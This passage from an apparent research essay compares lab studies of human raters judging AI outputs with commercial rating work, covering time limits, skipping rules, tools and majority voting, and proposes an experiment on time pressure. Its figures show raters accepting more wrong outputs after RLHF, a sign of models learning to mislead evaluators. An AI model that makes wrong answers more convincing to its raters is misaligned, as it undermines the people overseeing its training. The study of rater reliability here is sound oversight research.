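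The mix of right and wrong outputs probably limits this habit in the laboratory. Kirchner and colleagues gave each trainer a balance of right and wrong solutions, and most of the questions in Wen and colleagues' sample were split equally between those that both models got right and those that both got wrong. A commercial rater who checks a good model may see many right answers in a row. Overall, the short sessions probably make laboratory work easier for raters who already know the task, but harder for those still learning it.

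The rules on skipping have the opposite effect. The maths trainers had to guess if they ran out of time, raters in the debate experiment had to choose one of two answers, and Wen and colleagues discouraged "not sure". These rules are harsher than those of a vendor that lets raters skip tasks they can't judge in time, and about as harsh as GlobalLogic's rule since December 2024, which no longer lets raters skip a task because they lack expertise. Skipping also affects the measured error rate, since the remaining judgements are mostly on easier items.

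The effect of tools varies between experiments. The maths trainers could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, which clearly made their task harder than commercial fact-checking in this respect. Wen and colleagues let raters run programs on their own tests, but disabled copying so that raters couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. In the debate experiment, raters could click on a quotation to see the passage highlighted in the story. This was easier than a web search because they didn't have to find a source or decide whether it was reliable. Commercial raters can use the web and in some cases an AI model. The model may save minutes, but if it also wrote the answer under review, it could repeat its mistake.

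The effect of the number of raters is harder to determine. Parrish and colleagues had three people judge each question, while Wen and colleagues report the judgements of individuals. A company that collects several ratings per item can correct some individual mistakes, but only if most raters get the item right.

Suppose three raters judge each output independently and the majority decides. If each rater accepts a wrong output with probability p, at least two of them accept it with probability 3p² − 2p³. The table shows this probability for the false positive rates from Wen and colleagues' study.

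| Task and model | One rater | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, before RLHF | 29.6% | 21% |
| Programs, after RLHF | 47.9% | 47% |
| Reading with the general reward, before RLHF | 46.7% | 45% |
| Reading with the general reward, after RLHF | 70.2% | 79% |

A majority vote helps most with programs written before RLHF, and worsens results on the reading task after RLHF. It also widens the gap between the models, from 18 to 26 points for programs and from 24 to 34 points for the reading task. For these outputs, studying raters individually would make RLHF look less harmful than it would be with a panel.

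The calculation assumes that every wrong output is equally convincing. If some wrong outputs fool nearly everyone and the rest fool almost nobody, a majority vote would accept about as many wrong outputs as a single rater does. Adding raters would then hardly help, and the company would do better to pay one person to take longer.

### An experiment that could settle the match

These differences pull in opposite directions, and nobody can work out their combined effect by adding up minutes. An experiment could measure it by giving the same items to raters from one pool and assigning each rater at random to one of three conditions:

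- no time limit
- a production-style average of five minutes, with a running average on the screen and a warning when it rises too high
- a hard cap of five minutes, after which the item closes and the rater has to answer

The average and the cap should be the same length, so that any difference between those groups comes from the kind of limit. Each rater should stay in one condition, because Swaroop and colleagues found that people may keep working fast after a timer is removed. All three groups should get the same hourly pay and accuracy feedback. A later experiment could add a financial penalty for slowness and measure its effect separately.

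The items should resemble commercial work, with responses of 250 to 1,000 words, web access for raters, and some errors that can't be found from the text alone. Experts would need to check every response without a time limit to establish the gold labels. About a quarter of the responses should be wrong, so that most are correct and raters could develop a habit of accepting them. Some responses should come from a model before RLHF and some from the same model afterwards, to show whether the gap between the two shrinks when raters have more time.

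Raters should work full shifts for at least a week. At five minutes per item, a rater working eight hours a day for five days would judge 480 items and get about 120 wrong. Raters without a limit would judge fewer, so each rater should get the items in a different random order. If everyone used the same order, the slower group would judge only the first part of the list, and a difference in the items could look like an effect of time.

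About 25 raters per group would probably be enough to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 40%. This assumes raters without a limit take about ten minutes per item and differences between raters account for about 5% of the variation in whether people accept a wrong output. The 75 raters would work 3,000 hours, which would cost $45,000 at $15 an hour, plus the experts' time. Comparing the effect of RLHF between groups would take more people. A large vendor could run the experiment as part of its normal work, as long as it kept the experimental ratings from affecting anyone's pay or standing.

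The results should include how often each group rejected right responses and accepted wrong ones. If the capped group accepted more wrong responses than the group with an average target, and rejected no fewer right ones, hard caps would exaggerate the errors caused by a production target of the same length. If the two groups did equally well, a capped study could represent production work at that length, at least for this kind of item. Comparing both groups with the one without a limit would show how much of the error rate comes from time pressure.

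The researchers should also report the share of items that hit the limit. For the cap, these are the items on which time ran out, and for the average, the items that took more than five minutes. Both shares can understate how tight the limit was, because raters who know about a limit may hurry from the start. The share of items on which the group without a limit took more than five minutes is a better measure.
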